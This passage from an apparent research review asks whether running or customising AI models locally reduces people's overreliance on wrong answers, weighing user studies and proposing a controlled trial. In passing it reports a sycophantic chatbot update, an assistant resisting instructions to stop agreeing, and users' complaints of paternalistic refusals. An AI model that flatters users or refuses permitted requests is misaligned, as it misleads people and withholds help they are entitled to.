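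People don't always customise an AI independently, since 41% of participants involved the AI in the process. One asked it to improve its own instructions, believing it knew more about itself than they did. Others kept it out because they didn't want it to influence them.

Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which people feel they are shaping an AI although its provider still controls much of its behaviour. One participant tried to stop an assistant from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Ruth has no provider to overrule her, but her instructions could also fail to change habits her model learned in training.

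Some people use customisation to make an AI less agreeable. In the survey, 19% wanted more pushback, and one participant preferred a colder manner to feel more in control. An owner could do the same, or could ask for warmth and get more sycophancy.

The survey can't show how people react when a customised AI is wrong, but Skjuve and colleagues mention an experiment by Song and colleagues that tested this. People who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people who could adjust a model were less put off by learning how far its forecasts had missed. People who forgive a mistake have noticed it, but they may not be any more careful with the next answer.

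### Owning the model but not the answer

Using AI can also make people feel less ownership of their work. In *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less in control, less personally invested and less familiar with the work. These feelings were associated with a weaker sense of ownership, which accounted for their feeling less responsible.

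This doesn't contradict the studies of customisation, because it concerns ownership of the text, not of the assistant. Wei and colleagues also report that one respondent had used AI to write code without understanding much of it, and did not "even feel responsible for it".

Ruth may feel that the model is hers but its answers are not. The first feeling could make her think better of the answers, and the second would give her less reason to check them. However, Rose and colleagues measured only how responsible people felt, and someone who feels little responsibility for a text might still proofread it.

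### Whether people followed the wrong advice

The effect of control depends on what people can change, and much of the evidence concerns attitudes.

| What people did | Effect | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted a model's forecasts | More people chose the model | Choices, with money at stake |
| Chose the training algorithm | Less algorithm aversion | Willingness to use the algorithm |
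| Changed the model's inputs | No reduction in aversion | Willingness to use the algorithm |
| Corrected obvious mistakes | The system seemed less accurate, and trust fell in one of two analyses | Ratings |
| Corrected matters of opinion | No clear effect | Ratings |
| Trained a Tetris player | Trust rose with satisfaction | Ratings |
| Named or customised a shopping assistant | The assistant usually seemed more credible | Ratings and intentions |

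Being able to adjust a model's forecasts clearly increased reliance. Correcting obvious mistakes was the only activity in the table that seemed to make people warier. None of these studies reports how often people followed right advice separately from how often they followed wrong advice.

The forecasting experiments could have tested whether people adjust selectively, because every forecast had a correct answer. A selective person would have made large changes to the worst forecasts and left the good ones alone. Dietvorst and colleagues report how much people changed the forecasts and how accurate the final forecasts were, but not whether people changed the right ones. Participants often made the forecasts worse, and in the first round of the fourth experiment, people who could use the model freely were less accurate than people who had to accept its forecasts.

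Researchers could test selectivity by planting large errors in a few of the forecasts. If people with control caught more of these errors without making the good forecasts worse, control would have improved their judgment. But if they chose the model more often and then changed every forecast a little, they would keep most of each error. If they could adjust forecasts by at most two percentiles, a forecast that was 40 percentiles too high would still be at least 38 too high after correction. The third experiment suggests that such a tight limit would hardly discourage them from using the model.

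## Does running models yourself teach you to doubt them?

People in the forecasting experiments could change a model's answers, but they never had to get the model running or learn how its settings affect it. Someone who runs a model at home does both, and may end up less impressed by it. This is probably the best argument that control reduces deference, because it depends on what owners learn rather than how they feel about owning the model.

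Osman (2026) argues that local models give people inspection, friction and intuition. His essay urges people to buy a graphics card, the chip that lets a home computer run large models at a useful speed. Osman is an AI engineer and helps moderate r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models locally.

Inspection means that the user can see which model she is running, its instructions and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word. Friction is the annoyance of choosing a model, waiting for it to download and making it fit into memory, which Osman thinks slows people down. Intuition comes from watching a model invent a citation, defend it, apologise and invent another. Osman writes that "eloquence stops impressing you by default" after enough of this.

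On Osman's account, owning the hardware matters mainly because it gives people somewhere to practise. He doesn't claim that a local model's answers deserve more belief. He calls the graphics card a microscope and denies that it is "a firewall for your beliefs". He also tells people who can't buy the hardware to rent or share it, and he expects his readers to keep using hosted models. He cites no experiment on whether people who practise later accept fewer wrong answers.

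### Seeing how the system works

Suppose Ruth opens her model's settings and learns that she is running a compressed version at a high temperature. She now understands why the wording of its answers varies. That might make her check the claim about rice, or it might make her feel that she understands the model well enough not to.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether understanding a system helps people catch its mistakes. They gave 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. Pressing Tab showed up to five suggested continuations, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked,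 including how a language model produced the suggestions and how the software filtered them.

The people who got the explanation did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more mistakes, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, although people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much.

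There are several reasons to doubt that explanations make people careless. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. Only 42% of the people who got the explanation were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, and although the researchers found no sign that this mattered, they had too few participants to rule it out. The longer video may also have tired people. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who got the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the rest. The experiment does count against the assumption that explaining a system reliably makes people better at supervising it.

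The effect of an explanation may depend on what it covers. The longer video described how the assistant produced its suggestions, and hearing that software filters them could make them sound well checked. Osman, by contrast, wants people to notice that even an answer that sounds neutral reflects somebody's policies and business interests. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) comes closer to testing this idea. It found that people relied on an AI less when writing after being told about values it might have. That result supports Osman, but using an AI less doesn't necessarily mean rejecting its worst suggestions.

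Osman also expects people who run models to stop finding them uncanny and to see "a slab of matrices embedded in a stack of human choices". Whether that would reduce deference depends on which belief about the model changes. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people how capable they thought a language model was of consciousness and other mental states. The participants then made decisions and could revise them after seeing a language model's advice.

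People who thought the model more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, tended to take its advice less. The study is correlational, so it can't show that changing someone's view of a model would change how they treat its advice. But if the pattern holds for owners, Ruth could become certain that her model feels nothing and still defer to it as much as ever. To defer less, she would have to think it less intelligent, and it's not obvious that running a model has this effect, since some people are more impressed when they find that a file on their own laptop can write a decent letter.

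### Waiting and choosing

The evidence for friction is better. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments in which 2,440 people did mental tasks with outside help. They judged their own ability more accurately when the help was delayed or when they had to actively choose to get it. This held for general knowledge, memories of particular events and problem solving, so it probably isn't specific to one kind of task.

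These experiments measured how accurately people judged themselves. They didn't test whether a delay makes people reject wrong answers, though someone who knows how little she contributed has more reason to ask whether the source was reliable.

The bigger difficulty for Osman is when the friction occurs. In the experiments, people had to wait or choose at the time they got help. Most of the friction Osman describes comes earlier, when the owner is setting up the model. Suppose Ruth spends ten hours on setup and then asks 2,000 questions over the following year. That averages 18 seconds per question, but all of it is over before she asks about rice, when the model is already open and may answer in two seconds.

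A slow model would still make Ruth wait for each answer. But owners usually regard slowness as a fault, and she will probably get rid of it when she next buys a computer. She also has to actively choose to ask her model a question, but she would have to do the same with a hosted chatbot.

Deciding to ask for help also differs from deciding whether to believe it. Participants in the cover-letter experiment had to press a key each time they wanted suggestions, and some said this was one reason they felt in control. They still accepted suggestions that contained mistakes.

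### Watching a model fail

Osman's advice about intuition is to make a model "hallucinate in a domain where you know the truth", or invent things about a subject you know well. Ruth may never find out that her model was wrong about rice, but if she asks it about the street she grew up on, she'll notice most of its mistakes.

She needs to choose a subject like this because wrong text looks much like right text. "Ten days", for example, looks no more suspicious than "four days". *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes how eighth-grade students researching prophets for an assignment on the novel *Persepolis* copied down an AI's error without questioning it. The paper's researchers took a set of visual puzzles, originally designed to measure progress in AI, and turned them into a children's game in which an AI's mistakes are easy to see.

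The closest test of Osman's advice comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed common problems in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

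Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to help with six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better.

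These behavioural results are encouraging, but the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who didn't finish all six problems. If weaker pupils were more likely to be left out, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

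If the result is right, it supports Osman's view of practice and weakens the case for owning a model. The pupils had two hours of guided practice in asking whether an answer was any good. They did the science problems with public chatbots, mostly through DuckDuckGo's free service, so they had nothing to install and no weights to inspect.

Telling people to be sceptical seems to work less well. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes research by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people sorted images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse during the task. Urging them to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

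Ruth's experiments at home could leave her with a general distrust of her model. Suppose she asks it 20 questions about her home town and it gets eight wrong. If it gets only one in 20 wrong about food, she'll reject too many good answers by being equally suspicious there. Or she may conclude that the model is hopeless on local history and otherwise fine, in which case the exercise won't help her judge what it says about rice. To know how far to trust the model about food, she has to check its answers about food against a reliable source.

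Comparing models, which Osman also recommends, has a similar weakness. Ruth might try three models and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. She learns that models make mistakes, but she may also feel that she has found the good one.

### Whether knowing about AI protects people

Owners probably know more about AI than most people do, so it would help to know whether such knowledge reduces deference in general.

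*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) uses cross-country data and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. They are more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. People's views of how capable or ethical AI is did not explain the link. Tully and colleagues warn companies that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, which is roughly the effect Osman hopes for.

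But receptivity is interest in having AI do tasks, as The ARF's *Lower AI literacy predicts greater receptivity to AI, this study finds* explains, and someone can be keen to use AI without believing all its answers. How magical AI seems also depends on the task. Writing a poem seems to need a human, but Ruth can look up how long rice keeps in a leaflet, so she may never have found it magical that a chatbot can answer the question. Losing her sense of awe would then make little difference.

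Another line of research seems to point the other way. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to help them answer 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. On average, they got about 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more.

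That summary is too strong for the first experiment. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in how far people misjudged their scores. Two other parts of the literacy questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear link with overestimation. People also rated their own literacy, whereas Tully and colleagues measured what people knew. People who generally think well of themselves may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores, even if neither affects the other.

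The overestimation seems robust. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment with 452 people. Participants who used AI still overestimated their scores, even when offered a bonus for guessing them correctly. Owners risk mistaking their skill at running a model for skill at judging its answers.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether knowledge makes people reject wrong answers, which neither line of research did. In this small randomised trial, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails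 and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

The table sets the results beside those from the French workshop, where the choice was whether to accept a suggested prompt.

| What students accepted | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's correct answers (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| ChatGPT's wrong answers (Puppart and Aru) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
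| Good prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Poor prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 66.7% | 51.5% |

The Estonian students who read the full text accepted fewer answers, both wrong and correct. The drop for wrong answers could easily be due to chance, while the drop for correct answers was larger and statistically significant. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 percentage points to about 14, so if anything the students became less selective. Among the French pupils, the gap grew from about 13 points to 23, though this change could also be due to chance.

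The two hours of practice may explain why the French lesson seems to have worked better, but the studies differed in many other ways. The Estonian trial had only 36 students, so it could also have missed a real benefit. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance on other AI systems. They also cite a study in which clinicians not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those extremely familiar with it to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation.

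Their data also bear on friction. Students who took longer to decide about ChatGPT's wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of its correct recommendations. Students may have needed more time when they decided to disagree.

A lesson might do more to change which questions people ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. Afterwards, these people were less willing than a control group to ask it riskier health questions, and about as willing to ask low-risk ones. The difference was only in what people said they would do. Such a lesson would protect Ruth only if she recognised that a question about leftover rice is partly about food poisoning.

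### What members of r/LocalLLaMA doubt

Some evidence also comes from people who actually run their own models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA discussions between March 2023 and January 2025.

Some members ran models locally for reliability, after unannounced changes to a hosted service had broken their work. Others wanted privacy, including one who used models in therapy and had to protect patients. Many disliked the refusals of commercial models, which they considered paternalistic. These are mostly reasons to want independence from a provider, not reasons to doubt a model. Fewer refusals might make users less careful, if a model that used to send them to official guidance now answers the question itself.

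Another reason was cost, which bears more directly on Osman's argument. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (words or parts of words) cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest hosted service. When each extra question costs almost nothing, people can afford to experiment. Ruth could ask about rice 50 times in different words, and if the answers ranged from three days to ten, she would know not to rely on any of them. But if all 50 answers were "ten days", she might become more confident in a wrong answer.

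The forum's members test a lot. When someone posted impressive benchmark results, experienced members pointed out that the tasks might be cherry-picked, or reported that the model had failed their own tests. They complained when someone showed off a system for answering questions from documents without having measured its accuracy. When one member tested how much compression harms a model, others added their own results. People whose work was criticized often responded by running new tests or releasing a better version.

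This is real scepticism, and other people can find mistakes that Ruth would miss on her own. But members mostly doubt claims about models, such as how well one scores or how much compression damages it. A member who distrusts every published benchmark may still ask her favourite model about a rash and believe the reply. Lee and colleagues studied what people wrote in public and had no record of how those people treated answers at home.

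The sample probably exaggerates the criticism, too. The researchers chose the posts with the most comments in each topic, and people tend to comment more when they disagree. People who enjoy testing software are also more likely to join such a forum, so its members' critical habits don't show that running a model makes people more critical.

### When installation takes one click

The members would like less friction. For many of the people Osman writes about, the friction he describes as a feature is the main thing wrong with local AI. One member called installing a local model "a usability nightmare" and asked why it should be any harder than running Firefox. Lee and colleagues recommend that companies releasing models make them work with the community's software from the first day.

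Osman acknowledges that the tools have become easier, but argues that programs such as llama.cpp "still expose enough of the machinery to educate you". That is plausible for someone who runs llama.cpp by typing commands, but less so for Ruth if she installs a program with a chat window, clicks on the model it recommends and starts typing. She meets hardly any friction and never has to open the settings. She will notice the model's mistakes only if she looks for them or happens to know the right answer.

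As installers improve, the friction that forms one part of Osman's case disappears for everyone. Users can still inspect the model, but the experiment with the writing assistant gives little reason to think that this would make Ruth more careful. The best-supported part of the case is that people learn to doubt a model by watching it fail on subjects they know. That requires neither a difficult installation nor a local model, since anyone can quiz a hosted chatbot about their own street. Owning the model does make it easier to change one setting at a time and to know that nobody else has changed anything in between.

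It's also unclear how long the lesson lasts. Osman tells readers to keep breaking models until the models stop impressing them. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, which is little evidence about Ruth a year later, when her model has given her hundreds of good answers and she hasn't tried to break it since the weekend she installed it.

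## What do direct comparisons of in-house, local and corporate AI show?

People can learn to doubt a hosted chatbot too, so to find out what ownership adds, researchers would have to compare people using their own models with people using a company's. No published study seems to do this and also record whether people accept wrong answers. The closest comparison took place at a German university, where students and employees could use ChatGPT or a chatbot with the university's name on it.

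### One model under two names

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 526 people at a university, conducted between March and May 2025. The university had launched its chatbot at the end of 2024, and 5,593 people had used it by the time the survey closed. The chatbot's page showed the university's name and colours and each user's remaining monthly allowance. The university hadn't trained or fine-tuned a model. Unless users picked another one, their questions went to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden. ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4o at the time.

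The main results come from 116 people who used both chatbots at least once a month and rated each on five-point scales.

| Average rating | University's chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Noticing made-up facts | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Caution, such as checking answers elsewhere | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
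| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 |

Cohen's d here is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. The differences in trust, privacy concerns and noticing made-up facts are fairly large. The differences in caution and usefulness could easily be due to chance.

People had some reason to worry less about privacy, because the university kept their chats out of model training and processed them within the EU. Their impression that the university's chatbot made up fewer facts is harder to explain. Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions that invite common misconceptions to both chatbots, and the university's gave 25 false answers to ChatGPT's 19. If both were equally prone to error, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't show that the university's chatbot was worse, but it doesn't support the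 impression that it was better either.

The 68 participants who had never switched the university's chatbot to a different model still trusted it more than ChatGPT, by 3.60 to 3.09, so other models don't explain the gap. But the two versions of GPT-4o weren't quite the same. The university used a fixed one-line system prompt and a temperature of zero. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's version while the survey was running, and it released and withdrew its sycophantic update in late April.

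### What else could explain the gap

ChatGPT showed a reminder under the text box that it can make mistakes. The university's chatbot showed its warning only on the login page, so its users had less prompting to look for errors.

People also used the two chatbots differently. They used the university's mostly for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. Nearly a fifth used ChatGPT several times a day, while the most common answer for the university's was several times a month. Frequent users have more chances to catch a chatbot inventing things. Hannig and colleagues found no clear sign that frequency of use affected the gap, but they had only 116 participants.

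The survey always asked about the university's chatbot first, which may have affected the ratings of ChatGPT. Its three questions about caution were a poor measure, because people's answers to them were only weakly correlated. The survey may have missed a difference in how much people checked each chatbot's answers, and nobody observed whether they checked them at all.

People who regularly used only one of the two chatbots reported practically the same trust whichever one they used, which makes it harder to generalise from this study. The 70 who used only the university's chatbot rated their trust at 3.33, and the 217 who used only ChatGPT rated theirs at 3.27. The users of the university's chatbot still had fewer privacy concerns and reported noticing fewer made-up facts (3.40 against 3.75). Perhaps the trust gap appears only when people compare the two chatbots. If so, Ruth might say she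 trusts her laptop model more than ChatGPT while she uses both, but feel no special trust in it once she has given up ChatGPT.

Trust in the university doesn't explain the gap either, because people who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, by similar amounts. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, studied 405 people in China who had used both domestic and foreign AI. In that study, people with more trust in institutions did favour DeepSeek over ChatGPT more strongly, especially in how warmly they felt about it. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different models, so people may have been responding partly to differences in their answers.

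The gap in trust also didn't clearly depend on how much participants knew about the university's chatbot. Hannig and colleagues tested this with a five-question quiz, which included the false statement that the university had trained some of the models itself. About a fifth of participants got everything right and 15% got nothing right.

None of these people owned the chatbot, so the study is about how people respond to a company's model that carries a familiar institution's name. It measured self-reported trust and habits. It still gives owners a reason for caution, because people reported fewer errors from a system that was probably no more accurate.

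### A model that does run locally

User studies of truly local models are rare and small. In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026) built a tool for researchers who label passages in interview transcripts by theme, which takes a long time. These researchers often can't send confidential interviews to a company, so the tool uses an open-weight model that fits on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

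Four researchers each labelled a five-page transcript by hand, then spent an hour labelling it again with the tool. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements about the tool from 1 to 5. Their average privacy concern ranged from 3.25 to 3.75, depending on the question, even though the tool's purpose was to keep interviews on the device. One participant, who wasn't an engineer, couldn't be sure that the tool would stop outsiders from altering the data. Another wondered whether an open-source model might contain "malicious code to take user data".

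Ibrahim and colleagues found readable logs and exposed servers, so these worries were reasonable. Ngo and colleagues suggest that local tools should show users that nothing is leaving the machine, because people discount protection they can't see. At the German university, by contrast, people reported little concern about a chatbot that ran mostly on Microsoft's cloud. The two studies used different questions and very different participants, so their scores aren't comparable, but running a model locally doesn't guarantee that users will feel it is private.

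The four researchers were lukewarm about the tool's answers as well and rated their overall trust at 3.00. They were fairly happy for it to find relevant passages but doubted its labels. One noticed that the tool had picked out eight passages and then produced labels for ten.

This is weak evidence that people doubt local models, because the participants had just done the same work by hand and were well prepared to spot mistakes. They would presumably have spotted the same ones in a hosted model, but the study had no hosted version to compare. The participants also hadn't installed the tool themselves. Their comments about privacy and accuracy had different causes, and Ruth could likewise worry about who can read her questions without ever wondering whether the answers are true.

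### Changing only the description

A cleaner method is to give everyone the same model and vary what they are told about it. No published experiment seems to have described the model as "open source" or running on the user's device and then measured how far people followed its advice. Some experiments have varied who supposedly made the AI.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, 403 Americans debated GPT-4o. Half thought they were talking to "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and half to "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. The chatbot argued against each participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

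Before the debate, participants whose chatbot was labelled Chinese trusted its intentions less than other participants did, but trusted its competence no less. They then changed their minds about as much as the others, and conceded points and argued back about as often. Further statistical tests mostly supported the conclusion that the label made no meaningful difference to persuasion. From the trust questionnaire alone, the researchers would have concluded that the label made people wary.

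The debates concerned opinions, and people read the description only once. They might have reacted more strongly if the description had stayed on the screen, or if they had personal experience of what it described, as an owner does.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested labels on advice closer to Ruth's question. They showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

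| Supposed source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient follow it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

These figures cover questions about diet and chest pain. People rated the human nurse's advice higher, but the differences between the two AIs could be due to chance. Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Advice that fitted scored 3.46 for credibility, compared with 3.12 for advice that didn't. If that carries over to Ruth, her reaction to "ten days" will depend more on how odd the answer sounds to her than on where the model runs.

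However, the participants were judging what somebody else should do, and even the odd-sounding advice was accurate, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people reject bad advice.

One exploratory result may bear on people who self-host because they distrust large companies. Participants who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the "AI nurse", but not ChatGPT, as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Suspicion of an established authority can be part of why someone more readily believes an alternative.

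### Giving people settings to choose

Owning a model also lets people configure it, and one recent experiment shows how researchers might test the effect of that power while keeping the advice the same. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to judge how well three fictional applicants suited a job. Participants rated each applicant, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and then gave a final rating.

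One group could first tell the AI what to prioritise, such as work experience or communication skills, and whether to consider extra information such as photographs. These settings had no effect, because the researchers had written every recommendation in advance.

| What participants had | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation, with no settings | 0.06 |
| The AI's recommendation, after choosing its priorities | 0.30 |
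| A recommendation from a colleague who had used the AI | 0.25 |
| The AI's recommendation, after an experienced colleague had verified it | 0.33 |

People who chose the priorities gave the advice more weight, which fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that control makes people more willing to use a model. This was reasonable from their perspective, because they believed the advice now reflected what they cared about. An owner can make the same mistake with a real model if she adds an instruction, such as "be accurate", that doesn't change the answers.

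The result is shaky. The difference between having settings and having none had a p-value of 0.023, above the 0.0125 threshold the researchers had set because they were making four comparisons. With about 45 people per group and scores this variable, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.34 or larger, so they could well have missed a real effect of 0.24. The published test also implies a sample of 187 people, six more than the paper describes. Because the applicants had no correct rating, the study can't show whether following the advice more was an error.

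Only the colleague's verification made a statistically clear difference. Many people choose a local model because a knowledgeable friend or a forum recommends it. Such a recommendation might increase their deference more than any change they make to the settings.

### Who chooses to run a model

It would be easier to compare people who already run their own models with ChatGPT users, but people's reasons for self-hosting could also affect how much they defer to AI. Some are suspicious of AI companies or of AI in general, while others are so enthusiastic that they want a model running all day.

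Suppose that sceptics follow 50% of a model's wrong answers and everyone else follows 80%, regardless of who runs it. If sceptics make up 60% of self-hosters and 20% of ChatGPT users, the self-hosters will follow 62% of wrong answers and the ChatGPT users 74%. Ownership would seem to reduce overreliance by 12 percentage points even though it had no effect. If enthusiasts outnumbered sceptics among self-hosters, ownership could instead appear to increase overreliance.

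Researchers can ask people how sceptical they are and compare those with similar answers, but they can adjust only for differences they have measured. People also differ in how good they think the models are. In the r/LocalLLaMA discussions that Lee and colleagues analysed, remarks that open models were better than proprietary ones (12) were about as common as remarks that they were worse (11). Someone who thinks her local model is the best available has more reason to believe it than someone who accepts a weaker one for privacy.

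People also use different models for different jobs. Ruth might have a small local model edit her private letters and ask a hosted one about her taxes. She would notice a clumsy sentence in her own letter at once, but she could easily miss a wrong tax threshold. A researcher who counted the errors she caught would conclude that she was more careful with the local model, although she checked both equally carefully.

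Following the same people before and after they start self-hosting would help, but it wouldn't fully separate the effect of self-hosting from whatever led them to start. Someone may download her first model soon after a hosted chatbot's mistake embarrassed her at work, and she would probably have checked answers more carefully even if she hadn't downloaded it.

What people prefer isn't a reliable guide to what they will follow. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) examined who should decide which information an advice system takes into account. People liked a combination of experts and an algorithm best, then experts alone, then an algorithm alone. But people randomly assigned to one of these options relied on it equally, whichever one they got. Self-hosters' strong preference for local models could be just as poor a guide to how often they follow them.

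### The missing experiment

A good test would recruit people whether or not they had ever run a model, and ask each of them 20 factual questions. They would answer each question before and after seeing the model's answer, as in most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

All participants would see the same 20 answers, four of them wrong, in the same words and at the same speed. The researchers could include these errors without lying to anyone by picking an open-weight model, finding questions that it reliably gets wrong, and fixing its settings so that it gives the same answers on a laptop as on a server. They should choose mistakes that people seldom make on their own and that would do no harm if believed, so a question about leftover rice would be unsuitable.

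They would then randomly assign people to four groups.

| | No settings | Power to configure |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The model runs on a company's server | The same, and the participant sets it up |
| Local | The model runs on the laptop in front of the participant | The same, and the participant sets it up |

Crossing the two factors matters because a local model usually has more settings. If researchers compared only a configurable local model with a fixed hosted one, they couldn't tell which difference had changed people's behaviour.

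The settings have to work without changing the test answers. Zysk and colleagues suspect that their settings had less effect because the settings did nothing. One compromise is to let people actually change the model's name, its greeting and the layout of its answers while the factual content stays fixed. This would test only shallow control, so it would provide little evidence about someone who had fine-tuned her model for weeks.

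All four groups should see the same warning about mistakes, unlike the users at the German university. They should also have a link to a reliable reference, so the researchers can count how often people check instead of asking them.

Suppose the hosted groups follow 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If the local groups followed 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, the local label would have made people more selective. If they followed 80% and 70%, it would only have made them warier of all answers. If they followed 90% and 85%, it would have made them more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who recommend local models as a protection against deference would need to reconsider.

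### How many people it would take

Suppose each person sees one wrong answer, and the researchers want to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who follow it. The usual formula gives

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The second bracket measures how much chance affects each group's result, and the last one is the size of the fall. Because the formula squares the size of the fall, detecting a small one takes a very large sample.

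| Fall in following a wrong answer | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 58% | About 65 |
| From 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| From 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |

The fall to 58% is roughly what Shaw and Nave achieved with pay and feedback. An experiment with 65 people per group could therefore detect an ownership effect that strong, but it would probably miss a much weaker one, so a null result would be weak evidence that ownership has no effect.

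With 290 people in each of the four groups, or 1,160 in total, researchers could compare local with hosted separately for people with and without settings. They would need about 540 per group, or nearly 2,200 in total, to detect whether the settings *change* the effect of running locally, assuming that running locally reduced the rate from 80% to 70% for people with settings and had no effect on the others.

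Showing each person four wrong answers instead of one would reduce the number of people needed, but not to a quarter, because someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. If the correlation between a person's responses were 0.3, the 290 would fall to about 140. The number needed also depends on the starting rate. The 80% comes from puzzles with very tempting wrong answers. If only half of people followed a less tempting error, detecting a fall to 40% would take about 385 people per group.

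### From a label to a model of one's own

Even a large experiment of this kind would test only the effect of using a laboratory's laptop for an hour. Hamilton and Yao could randomly assign students to use their own phones because the students already owned them, but most people don't have their own AI model to bring to an experiment.

Researchers could get closer by recruiting people who want to run a model themselves but haven't yet. They would help a random half install one immediately. The other half would use the same model, through the same program, on a company's server for two months, and would then get help installing it. Everyone in the trial would have wanted to self-host, so the two groups would contain similar shares of sceptics and enthusiasts. Both groups would answer the 20 questions at the end of the two months.

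Some people in the local group would give up on the installation or return to ChatGPT. The researchers would have to test them anyway and count them in their assigned group. If they dropped these people from the analysis, the remaining owners would be the more patient and technically minded ones, and the trial would have the same selection problem as a survey of self-hosters.

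## How much should an owner defer?

If a trial showed that owners defer less, they might still be wrong to do so. Whenever Ruth rejects a correct answer, she loses the benefit of it, so we also need to know how much she should defer. Philosophers have debated this question for human experts, and they disagree mainly about what should happen to a person's own reasons once an expert has given an opinion.

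### Replacing one's own reasons

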